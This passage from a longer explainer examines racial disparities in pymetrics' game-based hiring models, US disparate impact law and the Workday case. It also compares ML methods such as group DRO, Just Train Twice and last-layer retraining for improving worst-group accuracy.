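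The games did not overtly reveal anyone's race. Pymetrics also constrained its models during training to avoid adverse impact, the legal term for a substantially lower selection rate for one group. In a 2021 study that the company funded, outside researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected had this constraint.

### How the four-fifths rule works

US regulators measure adverse impact with the impact ratio:

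impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, which dates from guidelines issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the gap is also statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues test significance with

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the highest selection rate, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If z is at least 1.96, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

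Suppose a tool recommends 60% of White applicants and 46% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.77. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 1.98 and the position shows adverse impact, but with 50 in each group, z is 1.40 and the position doesn't. The test can therefore miss a disparity in a position with few applicants that it would detect in one with many.

### Why the pooled figures look acceptable

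Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics' own researchers published a similar result in 2023, also using pooled data. But the US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found many that failed.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to White rate | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
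|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

Some of the hundreds of positions tested would fail by chance, so these counts include a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. Without it, 136 positions, or 17.6%, show adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers point out that the uncorrected count may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

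The flagged positions received 39,986 applications from Black people and 115,317 from Asian people. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of applications. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one of these positions.

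The gaps also varied by occupation. For Black applicants, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Gaps between men and women were rare.

Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Stanford HAI describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. A pooled figure can also mislead when Black applicants are recommended at lower rates for both jobs, as in this invented example.

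| Invented example | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 0.94 |
| Finance job | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 280 of 500 (56%) | 330 of 500 (66%) | 1 |

Black applicants have the higher pooled rate only because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends nearly everyone.

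In the real data, only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions probably explain little of the difference. More likely, many positions with small gaps diluted the large ones, and groups applied to different mixes of positions. The researchers' average of the impact ratios within positions was 0.84 for Black applicants, which is worse than the pooled 0.90 but still above the threshold, so an average can hide the positions that fail.

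New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. A vendor could pass an audit that merges data this way even if its tool produced the same disparities the researchers found.

### What could have caused the gaps?

The study does not identify which game features produced the disparities. Some could be proxies for race, if people from different groups tend to play differently for reasons unrelated to the job.

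The choice of training examples could turn such a difference into a lower score. Suppose that 60% of White people and 40% of Black people respond quickly in one game, and that speed has no bearing on the job. If 90% of the employer's staff are White and 10% are Black, 58% of the staff respond quickly. If the random profiles are half White and half Black, 50% of them show quick responses. Speed therefore helps to distinguish employees from the random profiles, so the model gives faster players higher scores.

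The designers had to take the makeup of the staff as given, but they chose the comparison group. If they drew random profiles with the same racial mix as the staff, 58% of both sets would respond quickly, and speed would not help the model tell them apart. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this explanation, and pymetrics' constraint on its models should have blocked at least the largest effects of this kind.

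The constraint may have failed because the applicants differed from the people whose data pymetrics used in training. The chest X-ray models had a similar problem when developers made them fair at one hospital and then used them at another.

Chance may also have contributed, because 50 employees is a small sample for a model with many features. Leino and colleagues showed that models trained on small datasets can give weak features too much weight. But purely random errors should disadvantage White applicants about as often as Black applicants. There was adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions and on White applicants in four, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

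The applicants may also have differed in ways that matter for the job. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability and no evidence on whether the scores predict performance. They cannot say, then, whether the tool rejected Black applicants who would have done well, or whether it was any good at choosing staff. London was the most common city in the data, and more applicants reported living in India than in the United Kingdom. If a position drew applicants from several countries, a racial gap could partly reflect differences between national applicant pools. The international spread also means that US law would not cover every position in the study.

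Missing data add to the uncertainty. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Of the 1,746 positions, 974 had too little information to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the affected positions and people. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since employers who allowed the question may differ from those who did not.

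Fortune's (2026) report on the findings included no reply from the vendor. Another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, four months before the period covered by the data ended, so the results do not describe the tools sold now.

### Rejection by every employer

A low score from one employer's tool matters less if other employers judge applicants differently. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one company. Someone whose style of play suited few models could therefore fail repeatedly.

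Among people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The figure would be about 3% if the decisions were independent and every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, though only 522 people applied to that many.

For comparison, the researchers reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is not quite fair to pymetrics, because Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, so even unconnected employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates.

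Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so applying more widely would help. In a simulation where people applied to positions like those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. These figures combine all racial groups, so they don't show which groups receive most of the repeated rejections.

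### What US law requires when nobody intended the disparity

US law calls this kind of harm disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants and neither was significantly related to performance, so the employer's lack of discriminatory intent was no defence. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. A claim now has three steps:

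1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

The pymetrics figures are relevant mainly to the first step. A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of a disparity but does not prove illegal conduct, and the study cannot show whether the scores were related to the job or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model.

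According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate impact. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on applying the doctrine to algorithms.

The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to even out the results. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better on it.

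The opinion would reduce disparate impact to a way of uncovering hidden intent. It presumes that aptitude tests and other selection procedures are job-related, and employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. If courts agreed, plaintiffs would find it very hard to challenge a tool like pymetrics with statistics alone. But the opinion guides federal agencies and does not bind courts, and the 1991 statute remains in force, so applicants can still sue.

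In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers record the demographics of their workforce, which would remove one source of information about who gets hired. The agency has also moved to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

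### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software, which screens applicants for many employers, without receiving an offer. In its July 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the U.S. District Court found that he had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. The court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). A vendor may therefore be liable for a disparity even though its clients make the final decisions.

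In May 2025, a further order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits".

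The pymetrics study shows why neutral inputs cannot settle whether a hiring tool discriminates, though it is not evidence about Workday's software. The applicants need selection rates for each position, and some of the most relevant figures may stay secret. Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), records a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a decision that applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age. The court had not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

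### The European deadline

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk by default, which places special obligations on vendors and employers. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include hiring tools. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change took effect in July. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could make it easier for vendors to obtain the data on race that was missing for most of pymetrics' applicants.

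## What reduces bias that comes from the algorithm, and what does it cost?

When training contributes to a gap between groups, engineers can try to narrow it by changing how they train the model on the same records. Removing weak features, predicting illness instead of cost and searching for a fairer architecture each address one cause. Most research has addressed a more common problem, in which a model relies on a shortcut and makes errors for the people for whom the shortcut is wrong.

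### Two tests with four groups each

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto scenes of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Their second test is the blond-hair task with CelebA photographs.

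| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Man, blond | 1,387 |

(Some later papers swap the landbirds and waterbirds in these counts.)

A model that used only the background would classify about 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly but misclassify every bird in the two mismatched groups. Its accuracy on the group where it performs worst, called worst-group accuracy, would be 0%. Misclassifying a bird is harmless, but the lender who relies on old bank accounts makes the same kind of mistake.

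### How the main methods work

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

minimise over θ: the largest, over all groups g, of [average loss in group g]

The training program keeps a weight for each group. During training, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × that group's loss), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The weights set how much each group's examples change the model. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 unit above the other's. After 100 updates of both weights, the group with the higher loss has 73% of the total weight.

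With ordinary settings, group DRO did little for CelebA because the network memorised nearly all the training pictures, the same problem that makes reweighting ineffective. Worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 41.1% whether the network was trained to minimise the average loss or the worst group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times as strong, which stopped the network from fitting every training picture. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with standard training.

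The model's accuracy also drops more between training pictures and new ones for small groups. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C set to 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

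Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's mistakes instead:

1. Train an ordinary model and stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Copy each of these examples a set number of times.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset.

Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the first model's mistakes. The model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land.

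Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), described in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaces only the last layer of a trained network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way on all the data, then discard its last layer and freeze the rest. They use logistic regression to fit a new last layer to a small held-out set with groups of equal size, which can take minutes.

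The simplest remedy is to balance the training data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried two versions. One discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. The other keeps every example but draws from each group equally often. Waterbirds appear in 85% of the images with a water background in the full training set but only half of those in the balanced set, where the background alone no longer helps predict the type of bird.

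### What the methods gain and lose

All the results below are for 50-layer ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. The first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the rest from the papers that introduced or tested each method. The validation set is the data engineers use to choose between versions of a model.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
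|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Validation | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Drawing equally from each group | Training and validation | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| Discarding to the smallest group | Training and validation | not reported | 89.1% | not reported | 85.6% |

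Every method with a reported average lost some average accuracy. The trade-off looks worse when counted in people. Among 1,000 new photographs with the same mix as CelebA's training set, eight or nine would show blond men. Group DRO would make three or four fewer mistakes about them than standard training, but 20 more mistakes overall. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a mistake harms each person, which accuracy doesn't measure.

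The table also overstates the advantage of the special methods, because standard training improves much with careful tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Standard training then reached 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group and 79.7% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 85.6% and 75.6% for Just Train Twice. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, each method's worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points, averaged over four tests. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, the same change lowered Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.1% to 40.6%. Group labels therefore matter most when engineers choose between trained models.

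Balancing can also lower worst-group accuracy. In a third test, a model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. Drawing equally from each group gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the shortcut helps with only a small part of these data, so removing it completely does more harm than good.

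Newer methods need fewer group labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* describes a first network that gives more weight to whatever it already fits best, which exaggerates the shortcut. A second network then learns what the first one missed. The method uses both networks' losses to select a tenth of the training images. An ordinary network trained on that tenth, without any group labels, reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. On MetaShift, another test with misleading contexts, it reached 79.4%, compared with 74.1% for group DRO and 73.2% for standard training with balanced classes.

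### Do the methods work for the reasons given?

Just Train Twice assumes that a network learns the shortcut first, so its early mistakes point to the people for whom the shortcut fails. Recent work supports this assumption. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved it for one small task in 2026, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports that a network trained on Waterbirds began responding to backgrounds much sooner than to birds.

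But early mistakes have other causes too. The shortcut works for blond women, yet they were 5.4 times as common among the first model's mistakes as in the data, probably because blond hair is rare in general. The Waterbirds dataset also contains some wrong labels, and a method that copies the examples a model gets wrong is likely to copy mislabeled ones as well.

DFR relies on the network having learned the core feature but given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched birds, and its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4%. The same network reached 94% when they put the test birds on plain grey backgrounds. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) report a similar result in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, where they added coloured squares to pictures of skin lesions and everyday objects.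 The networks learned the core features but used the squares whenever a test picture contained them.

This does not always hold. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the core feature well when it came from photographs of cars and trucks and digits predicted the label perfectly, which fits Yunis's later result. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) find that a network sometimes discards useful features before the last layer. They retrain on features from every layer and report large gains.

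Retraining the last layer seemed to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, and it was unclear why. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected a subtle effect of how networks arrange their features, but their experiments counted against it. When they varied the balance of both datasets, retraining helped only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm if the held-out set was less balanced. So DFR is mostly an easy way of balancing, since engineers need to balance only a small set and refit one layer.

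It is less obvious why discarding good data should help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that it can when extreme values are common and the classifier draws its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The most extreme of 3,498 examples usually lies further out than the most extreme of 56, so the larger group pushes the boundary towards the smaller one. Making the groups the same size evens this out. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) measures the information about the label that the background provides and the bird does not, and finds that reweighting the data sharply reduces it.

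### Missing labels and leftover shortcuts

All of this is much easier when somebody has already listed the shortcuts. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts eight existing methods by the labels they need, and five need group labels in the training or validation data. An employer may have no record of applicants' race, a gap that also limited the pymetrics study. Even with such records, Bissoto and colleagues argue, nobody could label every subtle correlation a network might use.

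Approximate labels help to some extent. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA with labels for whether each person wore lipstick, plus four irrelevant traits, instead of labels for sex. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true groups and 37.8% with standard training. Labels that software infers are riskier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several corrections using true labels and labels from an automatic tool. For one correction, results differed by more than 10 percentage points in some cases, and for some datasets the tool produced no usable labels.

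Dealing with a known shortcut can also lead a model to use another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from their lipstick model, it relied more on earrings. In *Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026), a penalty meant to make an income model use fewer features from US census records led it to drop education and working hours and rely on whether someone was a husband. Removing capital gains, the model's strongest shortcut, reduced that reliance. Changing a person's record to "husband" then altered 7.7% of predictions, down from 21.2%. These results come from one dataset with no reported repeats, so they show only that either outcome can happen.

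Methods that succeed on the standard tests may not work elsewhere either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group changed. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested a dozen methods on seven image collections, including faces and skin lesions, and found that many did not reliably beat well-tuned standard training. The most dependable improvement came from data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the pictures and was not designed for fairness. Tan and colleagues also warn that Waterbirds may be too simple to represent real fairness problems.

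### Equal accuracy that helps nobody

A method can also close the accuracy gap between groups by making the model less accurate for the better-served group. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues require that no group have a higher error than it had under well-tuned standard training. These invented figures show that the choice of rule matters.

| Invented example | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B | Gap |
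|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Model 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Model 3 | 95% | 84% | 11 points |

A regulator who demanded equal accuracy would pick model 1, which is no better for group B and much worse for group A. One who maximised worst-group accuracy would pick model 2, and the no-harm condition allows only model 3.

The case for the no-harm condition is strong in medicine, because a worse diagnosis for one patient does not help another. It is weaker when group A's advantage came from a shortcut that harmed group B. Applying the condition also means treating standard training as the fair starting point, although that baseline results from design choices.

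### Choosing between equally accurate models

Changing the training settings can matter as much as changing the method. When Sagawa and colleagues used standard training for one network on the same CelebA pictures, average accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 95.8%, but accuracy for the worst-performing group ranged from 25.0% to 47.8%, depending on the weight penalty and when training stopped. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases where many models are about equally accurate but treat people differently.

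Such differences can be large. With only two possible answers, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about as many as 20%. In the invented lending example below, each group has 500 applicants, 300 of whom would repay.

| Invented example | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants rejected (A, B) | 10, 40 | 25, 25 |
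| Bad loans approved (A, B) | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate (A, B) | 66%, 54% | 60%, 60% |

Both models approve 50 bad loans and turn away 50 good customers, so the lender has no obvious business reason to prefer the first. Model 2 is a less discriminatory alternative, which an applicant has to identify in the third step of a disparate impact claim under US employment law.

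Developers usually train many versions of a model before choosing one, so looking for such an alternative can be cheap. Tan and colleagues pick the standard model with the smallest value of

distance = √[(best A − A)² + (best B − B)²]

where A and B are the model's accuracies for the two groups, and "best" is the highest accuracy that any version reached for that group. Suppose the best figures are 95% and 88%. A model with 94% and 82% has a distance of 6.1, and one with 90% and 86% has a distance of 5.4. The rule picks the second, although with equally large groups both average 88%.

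Ganesh and colleagues trained models to predict income from census data, a task close to lending, and the models' fairness varied with the order of the training examples. Developers can therefore choose among alternative models, though one that is both accurate and fair may not always exist. If the recorded features predict repayment less well for one group, every accurate model may have a gap between groups.

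### Lucky winners and the duty to search

A search through many models can also find one that looks fair only by chance. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates, and measures each gap on 500 applicants per group. Chance alone would typically move a measured gap by about 3 points. If these chance errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 2 points, but that model's gap would be about 10 points on new applicants. With 5,000 applicants per group, the smallest measured gap would be about 7.5 points. A lender can guard against this by testing the chosen model again on records not used in the search.

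Pymetrics' hiring models showed adverse impact in many positions even though they were trained with a fairness constraint. Testing the models on past records that weren't used in training would reveal overfitting, but not a change in who applies.

The other dispute is over who has to search for a less discriminatory model. US employment law leaves this to applicants, although developers are far better placed to do it. Applicants don't have the training records or the rejected models and, as in the Workday case, may not get the vendor's bias-testing data either.

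If developers have that duty, someone has to decide when they have searched enough, since they could always train one more model, and how much accuracy an alternative can lose and still count as equally effective. Choosing a model because of its results for different racial groups may also look like a decision based on race, an objection close to the one the Justice Department makes to disparate impact law. The reply is that every candidate model applies one rule to all applicants, and the developer has to choose one of them anyway.
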